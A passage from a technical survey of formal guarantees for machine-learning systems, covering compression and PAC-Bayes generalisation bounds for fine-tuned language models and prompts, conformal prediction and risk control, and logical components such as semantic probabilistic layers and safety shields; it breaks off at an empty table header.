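2. A student with a much smaller adapter writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. The student has 16 trainable numbers for each of 249 weight matrices, or 3,984 in all.
3. Each number is rounded to one of five levels, and an arithmetic code, which spends fewer bits on common values, writes out the result.

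The description also includes 80 bits for the values of the five levels and 4 bits for the choice of five from ten options. The last column below is calculated here from Zhu and colleagues' formula. It includes 2.2 points for measuring the reward on a sample of 4,096 training prompts, with 64 answers to each:

| Task | Training prompts | Description | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
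| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries (text to SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

This agrees with the paper's statement that the guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy is also 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy, so the bounds prove that fine-tuning taught the model something that carries over to new prompts. Zhu and colleagues report the best bound among the ten options for the number of levels, but the 2.2-point penalty applies only if nobody used the 4,096 prompts to choose the model. If they compared the options on those prompts, the penalty should be about half a point larger.

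The teacher is useful because only the final student's complexity counts towards the bound. When Zhu and colleagues skipped the teacher and trained the small adapter directly by reinforcement learning, the bound was 15% lower on average. Ordinary LoRA on the same base model gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding.

### When the deployed model is not the compressed one

A common objection is that these bounds cover models that nobody uses. Dziugaite and Roy's bound covers a network with random noise in its weights. Zhu and colleagues' bound covers only the student, which keeps 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. The simplest reply is to deploy the model that has the guarantee and accept the loss of accuracy.

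Bazinet and colleagues offer another reply, which leaves the original network unchanged. Call the original network f and a simpler surrogate h. Whenever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two disagree, so

L(f) ≤ L(h) + P(f and h disagree)

A compression or PAC-Bayes bound limits the first term. The second needs no labels, so an exact binomial bound on fresh unlabelled data is enough. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with a test error of 5.84%, they obtained these bounds at 99% confidence for each part:

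| Surrogate | Its test error | Bound on its error | Bound on the original's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed adapter | 14.95% | 20.15% | 35.06% |
| Network with noisy weights | 11.33% | 14.04% | 28.13% |
| Network trained on a random subset | – | – | 17.36% |

By comparison, a norm-based bound for the same network was about 4 × 10²¹ percent.

The new bounds remain several times the real error because they can count the surrogate's mistakes twice. If h is wrong on 14.95% of images and f on 5.84%, then h is wrong and f is right on at least 9.11% of all images. Each of these images counts once as an error of h and again as a disagreement between h and f. Even with unlimited data, the bound in the first row could not fall below 14.95% + 9.11%, or about 24%.

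For the best result in the table, Bazinet and colleagues trained the surrogate on a random subset of the labelled data and used the remaining labelled images as a test set, so compression played no part. The other two surrogates are similar, because their priors were networks already trained on 50% to 70% of the data and barely changed afterwards. The compressed adapter added only 0.03 KB, and the noisy network had a KL divergence of 1.62 from its prior. Most of the learning took place while training the priors, which the bound does not penalise.

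The inequality may be more useful for checking a replacement model. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the weights of two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, to four bits and compared how the models classified product reviews before and after rounding. The best four-bit version of each disagreed with its original on at most about 2% of new reviews, according to the bound. Someone who already trusts the original can use this to bound the loss of accuracy from rounding, without labelling any new reviews.

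### Bounds for prompts

One can also adapt a language model by changing its prompt instead of its weights. A prompt is a short text, and the probabilities a language model assigns to texts can serve as the prior over prompts. Akinwande et al. (2023) showed that this prior gives bounds within a few percentage points of the test error when there are thousands of labelled images. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) tests the approach with about 160 examples.

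The task was to decide whether an online comment contains hate speech. Madras and colleagues searched automatically for the prompt with the best bound, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the prior came from an empty context, the best prompt was "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?", with a bound of 88%. They then added a sentence to the prior model's context saying that a prompt for hate-speech classification would follow. This made relevant prompts more probable, and the search selected "Is this hate speech?" Its prior probability was e^(−17.4), or about 25 bits. The training error was 13.1%, the test error 11.2%, and the reported bound 46.8% at 90% confidence.

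For a yes/no question, 46.8% is hardly better than guessing, and Madras and colleagues say it may not be low enough to be useful. Their printed formula actually gives 61% for the reported values, and halving its last term gives exactly 46.8%. The 46.8% bound still holds, because the formula is a simplified version of the Seeger-Langford bound, which gives 37% for the same values. The 37% bound is more informative than the published one, but it is still three times the test error.

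### Counting the features inside a model

In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) measure a model's complexity using its internal activations. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs one layer's activations by combining a few features from a large dictionary of M features. They replace the activations with this reconstruction, restrict it to a pool of P features, and apply the union bound over all possible pools of that size. A further term covers the difference in loss between the modified model and the original.

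| Model | Features in the pool | Bound on the loss | Loss from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 24,399 of 24,576 | 14.84 bits | 15.62 bits |
| Gemma-2B | 16,001 of 16,384 | 13.60 bits | 17.97 bits |

For GPT-2, the measured loss was 7.37 bits, and the penalty for choosing the pool made up almost all of the rest of the bound. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal interpret the result as a sign that sparse internal features explain generalisation, but the pool is not sparse, since it contains over 99% of the dictionary. Although the model uses at most 64 features at a time, the penalty does not depend on that number.

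The narrow margin over guessing is largely due to a loose count of the possible pools. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measure complexity by P ln(eM/P), an upper bound on the logarithm of the number of possible pools. For GPT-2 this is 24,575. But choosing 24,399 features to keep is the same as choosing 177 to drop, and the logarithm of the number of ways to do that is under 1,050. With the smaller value, the penalty falls from 7.0 bits to 1.4 and the bound from 14.84 bits to about 9.3.

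The better bound doesn't support their explanation either. The number of possible pools is small because the model uses nearly every feature. If it used all of them, there would be only one pool and no penalty, and the bound would be little more than an ordinary test of a finished model on new text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model gives a tighter bound. That bound's margin would be about 0.08 bits with their 70,000 test sequences.

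### Why not use a held-out set?

The same is true of most results in this area. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the best bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary train-test split. Zhu and colleagues prove the reason in a theorem about new data, which shows that the terms that depend on C drop out if nobody used the test prompts to choose the model.

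They also had many unused prompts, since each stage of training used at most 12,800 (200 steps of 64 prompts) of the 438,908 or more available. On 4,096 unused prompts, the held-out bound would have a margin of 1.9 points instead of 6 to 11, and it would also apply to the teacher. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, Bazinet and colleagues set aside 9,000 images to measure disagreement. If the classifier had misclassified 5.84% of those images, their labels would have given an upper limit of 7.4% on its error rate, far below 17.36%.

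A PAC-Bayes bound allows every example to serve for both training and certification. In principle this helps when labelled data are scarce, but that is also when the bounds are weakest. In the hate-speech example, 160 fresh comments with the same 11.2% error would give a limit of about 20%, and 80 would give about 23%, which is still better than 37%.

Another reply is that a test set's error estimate becomes less reliable as the set is reused. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every posterior simultaneously, so training can optimise the bound itself for any number of steps without invalidating it. In the hate-speech experiment, the prompts found using an informative prior also had lower test errors than a prompt chosen for its training accuracy, although the differences were within the margin of error.

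The strongest reason to compute these bounds is that they can explain why a model works on new data, whereas a test score can only show that it does. The student trained on mathematics can be described in 7,726 bits, less than a fiftieth of a bit for each training prompt. It cannot have memorised the answers to more than a tiny fraction of those prompts, so its accuracy on them must come mainly from rules that also work on new ones. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) takes such results as support for Wilson's view that flexible models generalise when they are biased towards simple, compressible solutions.

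How much a bound explains depends on what the decoder contains. Zhu and colleagues' bounds explain why the effects of fine-tuning carry over to new problems, but not why Qwen3.5-4B could do mathematics before fine-tuning, because its four billion weights are part of the decoder and don't count towards the compressed size. Lotfi and colleagues' bounds explain more in this respect because they cover pretraining.

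The explanation also applies directly only to the compressed model. The original might generalise for the same reason, which is plausible given a student that keeps up to 97% of its teacher's accuracy. But a network can generalise even if nobody has found a short description of it, so a vacuous compression bound is not evidence of overfitting.

### Draws that are not independent

All of these bounds assume that the training examples are independent draws from the distribution on which the model will be used. For text, it is difficult to decide what counts as one draw. Lotfi and colleagues treat each document as a draw. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts tokens instead, which makes n much larger. But each token depends on the text before it, so the proof compares the token's loss with the expected loss given that text. The resulting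 bound covers new continuations of the contexts in the training data, which is a weaker guarantee than one for new documents.

The database queries have the same problem as MNIST's test digits, many of which came from the same writers. Zhu and colleagues' 2,544,390 questions cover only 16,583 databases, an average of 153 questions each. Their bound is reasonable for new questions about the same databases. For new databases, it would be safer to count each database as one draw, which would raise the main part of the penalty from about 3 points to 41.

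The prior must also be independent of the training data, and a pretrained model may not be. The general-knowledge prompts include questions from MMLU, a public benchmark several years older than Qwen3.5-4B. If the model's developers trained it on some of those questions, the decoder already contains information about the sample, and the theorem no longer applies. A held-out set of the same public questions would have the same problem. Questions written after the base model was finished would avoid it for both the training sample and the held-out set.

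When the distribution changes, the only remedy so far is to collect labelled data from the new one. Zhu and colleagues did this by testing each of their four students on the other three tasks. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's measured accuracy. The student trained on mathematics gained the most, with a guarantee 25.9 points above the base model on general knowledge, while the one trained on database queries did worse than the base model at mathematics. These guarantees are valid, but they are held-out test bounds and do not depend on the length of the student's description.

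## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

The generalisation bounds limit how often a model's single answer is wrong. Conformal prediction instead returns a set of answers for each input. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, say 10%, and the set leaves out the true answer at most 10% of the time. The probability that the set contains the true answer is called its coverage. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), Vovk, Gammerman and others developed the idea in the late 1990s, and Papadopoulos and others introduced the most common version, split conformal prediction, in 2002.

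### From scores to sets

Split conformal prediction takes a finished network and a calibration set, which consists of n labelled examples that played no part in training. It has four steps:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when label y looks wrong for input x. For the digit classifier, a common choice is 1 minus the softmax value of y.
2. Compute the score of each calibration image with its true label.
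3. Let k be (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate. The threshold q is the k-th smallest of the n scores.
4. For a new image x, return every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

With 999 calibration images and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.6, the prediction set contains every digit with a softmax value of at least 0.4. An image with softmax values of 0.5 for 7 and 0.45 for 1 gets the set {1, 7}, and an image on which no digit reaches 0.4 gets an empty set. If k is larger than n, there is no k-th smallest score, so the set must contain every label. At 90% coverage, this happens with fewer than nine calibration examples.

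### Why the sets cover the truth

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that reordering the examples doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution and cards from a shuffled deck are both exchangeable, although the cards are not independent.

Add the new image, with its true label, to the calibration examples. This gives n + 1 exchangeable scores, because the network and the score function were fixed beforehand. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when the new score is at most q, the k-th smallest of the other n. If there are no ties, this happens exactly when the new score is among the k smallest of all n + 1. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so

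coverage = k/(n + 1)

Because k is rounded up, coverage is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). For 999 examples, these bounds are 90% and 90.1%, and the exact coverage is 900/1,000, or 90%, because k needed no rounding. Ties can only raise the coverage.

The proof does not require the network to be accurate or its softmax values to be true probabilities. A poor network achieves the same coverage as a good one, but with larger sets.

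### Average coverage and individual inputs

The 90% is an average over draws of both the calibration set and the new input, so coverage with a particular calibration set can be higher or lower. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, if the examples are independent draws and no scores tie, this coverage has the same distribution as the 900th smallest of 999 uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is just under one percentage point, and it falls below 88% for about 2% of calibration sets. Using the 922nd smallest score as the threshold would give at least 90% coverage with 99% confidence.

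A stronger requirement is 90% coverage for each input separately. When coverage is 90% on average, it can still be much lower for some kinds of input. Suppose that 80% of digits are neat and always score below 0.3, while 20% are messy and have scores spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.9. The threshold is then about 0.6, and the sets cover all the neat digits but only half of the messy ones, which averages to 90%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under the age of 25.

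For a few groups chosen in advance, using a separate threshold for each group guarantees 90% coverage within each. The threshold for messy digits would be about 0.84, so their prediction sets would include every digit with a softmax value of at least 0.16. However, each group needs its own calibration examples, and the program must be able to identify a new image's group without using its label.

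No useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input if the inputs vary continuously and nothing is known about the distribution. Barber and colleagues credit this result to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014). The proof starts with any method that has such a guarantee, any distribution P, and any image x with any label y. It then changes P slightly, so that a tiny share ε of draws is exactly this image with this label. Since x had probability zero under P, y is now its only label, and the method must include y in the set for x at least 90% of the time. If ε is far smaller than 1/n, the calibration set of n examples almost certainly contains none of the added draws. The method then has the same calibration data as it would under P, so it must include y just as often under P, however absurd y is as a label for x.

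The same argument works for every label, so the method is no more informative than one that ignores the image and returns all ten digits 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. When the method predicts a number instead of a label, its prediction intervals have infinite expected length.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker goal, 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One crude method is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. At most 0.5% of all predictions then miss, so even if every miss falls within one tenth of the population, at most 5% of that group's predictions miss. The resulting prediction sets are usually very large, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better if the groups can be arbitrary. A useful guarantee therefore has to restrict the groups, for example to patients who resemble each other.

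### When new inputs differ from the calibration set

If the share of messy digits rises from 20% to 60% after calibration, coverage in the example drops to 40% + 30% = 70%. The new images are no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

One repair is to weight each calibration score by the ratio of its kind of input's new frequency to its old one. Messy digits get a weight of 3 and neat ones a weight of 0.5. The weighted threshold is about 0.8, which covers five sixths of the messy digits and restores average coverage to 90%. The new image also gets its weight, as if its score were infinite, which replaces the "+ 1" in the formula for k. The method assumes that the weights are correct and that the relation between images and labels has not changed. The weights are usually estimates, and errors in them can lower the coverage.

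Another repair adjusts the threshold as new labels arrive, an approach that Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021 as adaptive conformal inference. In a simple version, the threshold rises by γ(1 − α) after each miss and falls by γα after each success, where γ is a small step size. After T predictions with M misses, it has moved by γ(M − αT). The scores lie between 0 and 1, so a threshold above 1 cannot miss and one below 0 always does. The threshold therefore never moves by more than 1 + γ in total, and

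|M/T − α| ≤ (1 + γ)/(γT)

With γ = 0.01 and 10,000 predictions, the error rate is within about one percentage point of the target. This holds for any sequence of inputs, even one chosen by an opponent. But the method needs the true label after every prediction, and it guarantees only average coverage over the long run. Returning every label nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would also meet a 90% coverage target.

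An attacker who alters new inputs also breaks exchangeability, because the calibration images are unaltered. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits Gendler and others with showing in 2022 that ordinary conformal sets then lose their coverage. The standard defence assumes that the attacker replaced the original image x with an image x′ at most a distance r away. For each label, the program computes a proven lower bound on the score over all images within r of x′, and includes the label if that bound is at most q.

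This works because the ordinary set for x contains the true label y with probability at least 90%. Whenever it does, s(x, y) ≤ q. Since x is within r of x′, the lower bound can't exceed s(x, y), so the robust set contains y as well.

Any method that bounds a network's output over a region can provide the lower bound. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant. If the score has Lipschitz constant L, the lower bound is s(x′, y) − Lr. With q = 0.6 and Lr = 0.2, every digit with a softmax value of at least 0.2 enters the set, so a set can contain up to five digits instead of two. Gendler and others instead used randomized smoothing, and *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the number of noisy copies it needs to one per input.

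### Errors other than a missing label

A missing label is not always the right measure of error. A program that marks tumours in medical images, for example, should find most of each tumour's pixels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the guarantee to any loss that has an upper limit B and never rises as the output becomes more cautious. Let λ measure caution, so that a larger λ marks more pixels, and let R(λ) be the average loss on the n calibration examples. The method chooses the smallest λ with

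(n · R(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

and the expected loss on a new example is then at most α.

The proof compares this λ with the smallest λ′ at which the average loss over all n + 1 examples, including the new one, is at most α. λ′ depends on the new label, which is unknown. But the new loss is at most B, so λ′ is at most λ, and the new loss at λ is no higher than at λ′. By exchangeability, the expected new loss at λ′ equals the expected average over all n + 1 examples, which is at most α.

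Conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 if the prediction set omits the true label and 0 otherwise. With 999 examples and α = 0.1, the rule allows up to 99 misses, since (99 + 1)/1,000 = 0.1, so the threshold is again the 900th smallest score.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10% on the average share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The limit applies to the average over images, so the program could miss the whole polyp in one image out of ten and still meet it.

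The guarantee can fail completely if the loss sometimes rises with λ. The share of marked pixels that are wrong is such a loss, since marking more pixels can raise or lower it. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a case in which the expected loss is almost B whatever the target. Replacing each loss with its highest value at any larger λ always restores the guarantee, but this is useful only if the loss rarely rises. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on stability, meaning roughly that one more example hardly changes the result, and extends the guarantee to stable methods with other losses.

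### Language models

Conformal prediction applies directly to a language model that chooses from a fixed list of answers, but the model's probabilities depend on its settings as well as its weights. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tests what happens when these settings change after calibration. The experiments used eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, four multiple-choice and classification benchmarks, and twelve configurations that combined three number formats (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit) with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. The conformal score was 1 minus the probability of the answer, and the target coverage was 90%.

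For the benchmark MMLU-Pro, they fixed the deployed configuration at 4 bits and temperature 0.5 and varied the one used for calibration:

| Calibration | Coverage, averaged over the eight models |
|---|---|
| Same configuration as in use | 90.2% |
| Another configuration, average of eleven | 63.9% |
| Another configuration, worst case | 50.8% |

Temperature can have this effect because dividing the logits by a smaller number exaggerates the differences between answers. Suppose there are two answers and the wrong one has a logit 2 higher than the right one. The right answer's score is 0.73 at temperature 2 and 0.98 at temperature 0.5, so a threshold of 0.8 calibrated at temperature 2 would exclude it at temperature 0.5. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that coverage failed mainly at low temperatures, and that some other mismatches did little harm or even raised coverage, so the MMLU-Pro figures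 are not typical of every mismatch. If the deployed configuration is known, calibrating on it solves the problem. If it may vary within a known list, calibrating on every configuration in the list and using the largest threshold also works, but produces larger sets.

Free-text questions have too many possible answers to list, so a common alternative is to split a model's answer into claims and delete the doubtful ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to calibrate this. Another model gives each claim a credibility score. For each of the n calibration questions, the method records the highest score of any false claim, and it sets the threshold to the k-th smallest of these values. By the rank argument, the highest-scoring false claim in a new answer is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α, in which case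 keeping only the claims above the threshold removes every false one.

An answer with no claims left counts as entirely true. If false claims often score as high as true ones, a high target raises the threshold until few claims remain, and Chen and colleagues found that many filtered answers were empty at high targets. When they calibrated on claims from GPT-4 and filtered answers from the small model Qwen3-4B, the share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Another language model supplied most of their labels for true and false claims, so the guarantee is relative to that model's judgement. The guarantee also covers only the list of remaining claims. According to *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026), using a language model to turn that list back into fluent text may introduce new false claims.

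A system can also decline to answer when its confidence score is low. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, looked for score thresholds that would keep the average error among the answers given below a target, with 90% confidence. This guarantee is stricter than one on the expected loss. The best method found a valid threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, where every target was 20% or less.

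Thresholds set on one dataset also missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers to another, and online adjustment didn't fix this at any of seven step sizes. But the update rule as printed lowers the required confidence after a bad answer, which makes the system answer more often. If the experiments used that rule, they are weak evidence about online adjustment in general. Even with the sign reversed, the rule would count each refusal as an error of zero, so a system that answers a quarter of all questions could meet a 10% target with errors in 40% of its answers.

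Much of the difficulty is simple arithmetic. Let μ be a model's average error when it answers everything, and suppose it now answers only a share p of questions, with an average error of at most α. Its error on the rest is at most 1, so μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), and the share it declines must be at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the models' average error was 80.4%. Reducing the error on answered questions to 10% would require declining at least 78.2% of all questions. A better confidence score or more calibration data can bring a system closer to this minimum, but only a more accurate model can lower it.

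## What a logical component guarantees by itself

Some properties of a hybrid system follow from how its parts fit together, so they hold for every input and can be established without searching an input region or drawing samples. These properties depend on where the logic is applied. It can derive the answer from the network's predictions, shape the training loss, restrict the output, or override a controller's actions.

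### Rules that derive the answer

In DeepProbLog, a programming language that Manhaeve and others introduced in 2018, a neural network identifies concepts in the input and a logic program derives the answer from them. The standard test is to add two handwritten digits. The program contains the rule for addition, and the training data label each pair of images only with its sum, so the network has to learn to recognize individual digits from those labels.

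The network gives each possible digit a probability, and the program has to combine these uncertain readings. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, describe the usual way to do this, the weighted model count:

P(y | x) = the sum of P(c | x) over all concept assignments c that lead to the answer y

Suppose the network gives the first image a 60% chance of being a 1 and a 40% chance of being a 7, and the second a 60% chance of being a 2 and a 40% chance of being an 8. If the two readings are independent, the sum is 3 with probability 36% and 15 with probability 16%. It is 9 with probability 48%, because both 1 + 8 and 7 + 2 equal 9. The system therefore answers 9, although the most probable digits are 1 and 2.

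For every input, the logical component correctly computes the probabilities of the sums from the probabilities the network assigns to the digits. As the example shows, this doesn't guarantee that the answer is the sum of the most probable digits, or that the network read the digits correctly.

The rules themselves may also be uncertain. In *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) train a system on pictures of Sudoku puzzles and their solutions. The system learns to read the pictures and to identify the constraints a solution must satisfy, and an exact solver then applies the learned constraints. Li and colleagues take measures to keep training from producing trivial or duplicate constraints. If the column constraint were missing, the solver could return a grid that had two 5s in one column but still satisfied every rule the system had learned.

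### Rules in the training loss

The semantic loss, which Xu and others introduced in 2018, adds the negative logarithm of a weighted model count to the training loss. For example, a traffic light's red and green lamps are never on together. If the network gives them independent probabilities r and g of being on, the constraint holds with probability 1 − rg and the extra loss is −ln(1 − rg). This is 1.27 for r = 0.9 and g = 0.8, and 0.09 for r = 0.9 and g = 0.1.

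The semantic loss is not used after training, so nothing prevents the network from returning 0.9 and 0.8 on a new image. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) shows this on maps from the game Warcraft, where the task is to mark the lowest-weight path between two corners. A network trained with the semantic loss can still mark squares that don't form a path. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) adds that a penalty always permits some violations in return for a lower loss elsewhere. A held-out test can still bound how often violations occur, and it needs no labels when the constraint concerns only the output. But this guarantee is statistical, and the same test would work for a network trained without the semantic loss.

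### Layers that admit only permitted answers

A semantic probabilistic layer replaces the network's last layer and stays in place after training. Let q(y | x) be the probability that the network would otherwise give to the answer y, and let k(y) be 1 if the rules permit y and 0 if they forbid it. The layer computes

P(y | x) = q(y | x) · k(y) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of q · k over all answers. For the traffic light with r = 0.9 and g = 0.8, q gives 72% to both lamps being on, 18% to red alone, 8% to green alone and 2% to neither. The layer removes the first case and divides the others by 0.28, which leaves 64%, 29% and 7%.

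A forbidden answer has k = 0 and hence probability zero, whether the input is a clear photograph or random noise. This holds as long as Z is positive, which requires the rules to permit at least one answer. The layer guarantees that the answer satisfies the rules, but whether the answer is correct still depends on the network. On the Warcraft maps, the layer always returns a connected path, though not necessarily the minimum-cost one. Similarly, in the traffic light example, the light may have been green.

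Computing Z by listing every answer would be hopeless for hundreds of labels. Ahmed and colleagues instead translate the rules into a circuit of sums and products before training. Suppose an image can have the labels cat, dog and animal, and both cat and dog imply animal. Five of the eight combinations are permitted. If the labels have independent probabilities c, d and a, then

Z = a + (1 − a)(1 − c)(1 − d)

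The first term covers all four combinations with animal, and the second covers the only one without it. Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, but Marra and colleagues warn that the circuit can be exponentially larger than the formula, so the guarantee is available only for rules that compile into a circuit of manageable size. Work on such layers continues, for example in *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025).

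### Shields

A controller acts repeatedly, so an action that breaks no rule now can make a later violation unavoidable. A shield is a program that monitors a controller's proposed actions and overrides them when necessary. *Follow the STARs* (2025) also requires minimal interference, meaning that the shield intervenes only if a violation would otherwise be certain.

A small example shows how a shield looks ahead. A vehicle is d cells from a wall and moves v cells per step. At each step the controller raises, keeps or lowers v by one, and the vehicle then moves. Full braking from speed v takes (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 further cells, so the vehicle can still stop if

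d ≥ v(v − 1)/2

Suppose d = 5 and v = 2, and the controller proposes to accelerate. The vehicle would then be 2 cells from the wall at speed 3, but stopping would take 3 cells. The shield rejects the proposal and keeps the speed at 2, which leaves the vehicle 3 cells from the wall when it needs only 1 to stop. Whenever the inequality holds, braking leads to another state in which it holds, so the shield always has a safe action available. If the vehicle starts in such a state, it never hits the wall, however badly the controller was trained.

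The proof assumes nothing about the controller, but it does assume that the model of the vehicle is correct. On ice, where the brakes have no effect, the vehicle in the example goes from 5 cells away from the wall to 3, then to 1, and then hits it, even though the shield approved or ordered every action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) calls the need for an approximate model of which actions are unsafe the method's main downside, and argues that this need is unavoidable when safety depends on the state of the environment. A shield also needs the current state, so if a network estimates d from a camera image, the guarantee depends on that estimate too.

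A shield can also operate during training. Without one, a controller that learns by trial and error would have to crash before it learned to avoid crashing.

### A rule about the detector and a rule about the road

Marra and colleagues state that a logical guarantee covers what the user wanted only if the symbols have the meaning that the specification assumes. This limits the common argument that explicit logic makes hybrid systems trustworthy. In the driving example from the first section, the car must brake whenever the light is red. An output layer or shield can ensure that the car always brakes when the network detects a red light, but not when the network misses one. If the detector misses one red light in a hundred, a car that meets 1,000 of them will drive through ten on average, and the log of its decisions will contain no violations.

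The rule is still useful because it reduces a question about the whole car to one about the detector. If the brakes work, the car ignores a red light only when the detector misses it. False alarms make the car stop needlessly but don't make it run red lights, so a designer can accept more of them in return for fewer misses. Logic can also make the system safer than its parts. If the car brakes when either of two detectors reports red, and each misses 1% of red lights, the car drives through at most 1% of them. If the misses are independent, it drives through 0.01%. If the misses happen mostly when low sun blinds both cameras at once, the rate would be much closer to 1%.

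### How errors combine

Most rules need several concepts to be right at once. Suppose a system adds ten handwritten digits and reads each correctly with probability 98%. By the union bound, the chance of at least one misreading is at most 10 × 2% = 20%, so the sum is correct at least 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten readings are correct with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

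Only the 80% is guaranteed. It is the exact probability of reading all ten digits correctly if no two errors occur together. If errors always affect all ten digits at once, all ten are read correctly 98% of the time. The sum can be right slightly more often than the full set of digits, because two errors may cancel. With 30 digits, the union bound falls to 40% and the independent estimate to 55%. With 50 digits, the union bound is zero, so it guarantees nothing even though the addition itself is always correct.

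Experiments show a similar decline. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) reports a system that adds two 4-digit numbers correctly 92.5% of the time and two 15-digit numbers 77.3% of the time. If errors are independent and rarely cancel, both figures correspond to about 99% accuracy per digit. The other methods that finished the 15-digit task scored between 73% and 79%, so the choice of reasoning method mattered less than the number of digits.

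### The independence assumption

Independence also enters in another way, as an assumption about the network's output. Most probabilistic hybrid systems compute the probability of a combination of concepts by multiplying separate probabilities:

P(c | x) = P(c₁ | x) · … · P(cₙ | x)

For 20 yes/no concepts, the network then outputs 20 numbers instead of about a million. The assumption also makes the weighted model count easier to compute, though computing it exactly remains #P-hard in general.

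The 2024 paper by van Krieken and colleagues criticises this assumption. In the traffic-light example, the semantic loss reaches zero only if rg = 0, so the network must give one lamp zero probability of being on. It cannot represent an even chance of red alone and green alone, because r = g = ½ gives a 25% probability to both being on. Under any constraint, an independent distribution gives some probability to every combination of the concepts it leaves open, so the loss reaches zero only if the concepts it has fixed guarantee the constraint by themselves. For two digits with a sum of 3, fixing one digit is not enough, and the network must put all its probability on one of the four pairs. Training therefore favours overconfident readings. It can also get stuck, because a gradual move from one pair to another passes through a higher loss.

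In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires reply that the 2024 analysis considers only examples that satisfy the constraint. They represented the lamps by handwritten digits, 1 for on and 0 for off, and trained independent networks in DeepProbLog on both permitted and forbidden pairs. The networks learned to read the digits almost perfectly, because a forbidden pair must be two 1s. Without the forbidden pairs, the networks read every digit as 0. A single network with one output for each of the four combinations doesn't assume independence, but it failed to tell the three permitted combinations apart.

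They also argue that independence doesn't limit what DeepProbLog can express. A program can toss one fair coin and turn on red for heads and green for tails, which gives the even chance described above. But the programmer has to add the coin as an extra variable, and standard benchmarks come with fixed programs that lack it.

A few months later, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, answered with a task in which forbidden examples don't help. The system receives two digits, each 0 or 1, and is trained only on whether they differ. Reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gives the same answers, so the data can't determine which reading is right. An independent model learned to answer correctly in all 20 training runs, but in 11 it learned the swapped digits with high confidence.

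A model that represents its uncertainty accurately would give each of the two readings a probability of 50%. An independent model can't do this, because giving each digit a 50% chance separately spreads the probability evenly over all four pairs, so the correct answer gets a probability of only 50%. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that independent models can represent such uncertainty only in rare cases, essentially when the rules fix some concepts completely and don't constrain the others at all.

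They also tested models without the assumption, using both the semantic loss and a loss that rewards spreading probability evenly over all readings consistent with the answer. The sequential model in the table predicts one digit first and then the other in light of it. Calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model and loss | Traffic light: digits right | Traffic light: calibration error | Differing digits: digits right | Differing digits: calibration error |
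|---|---|---|---|---|
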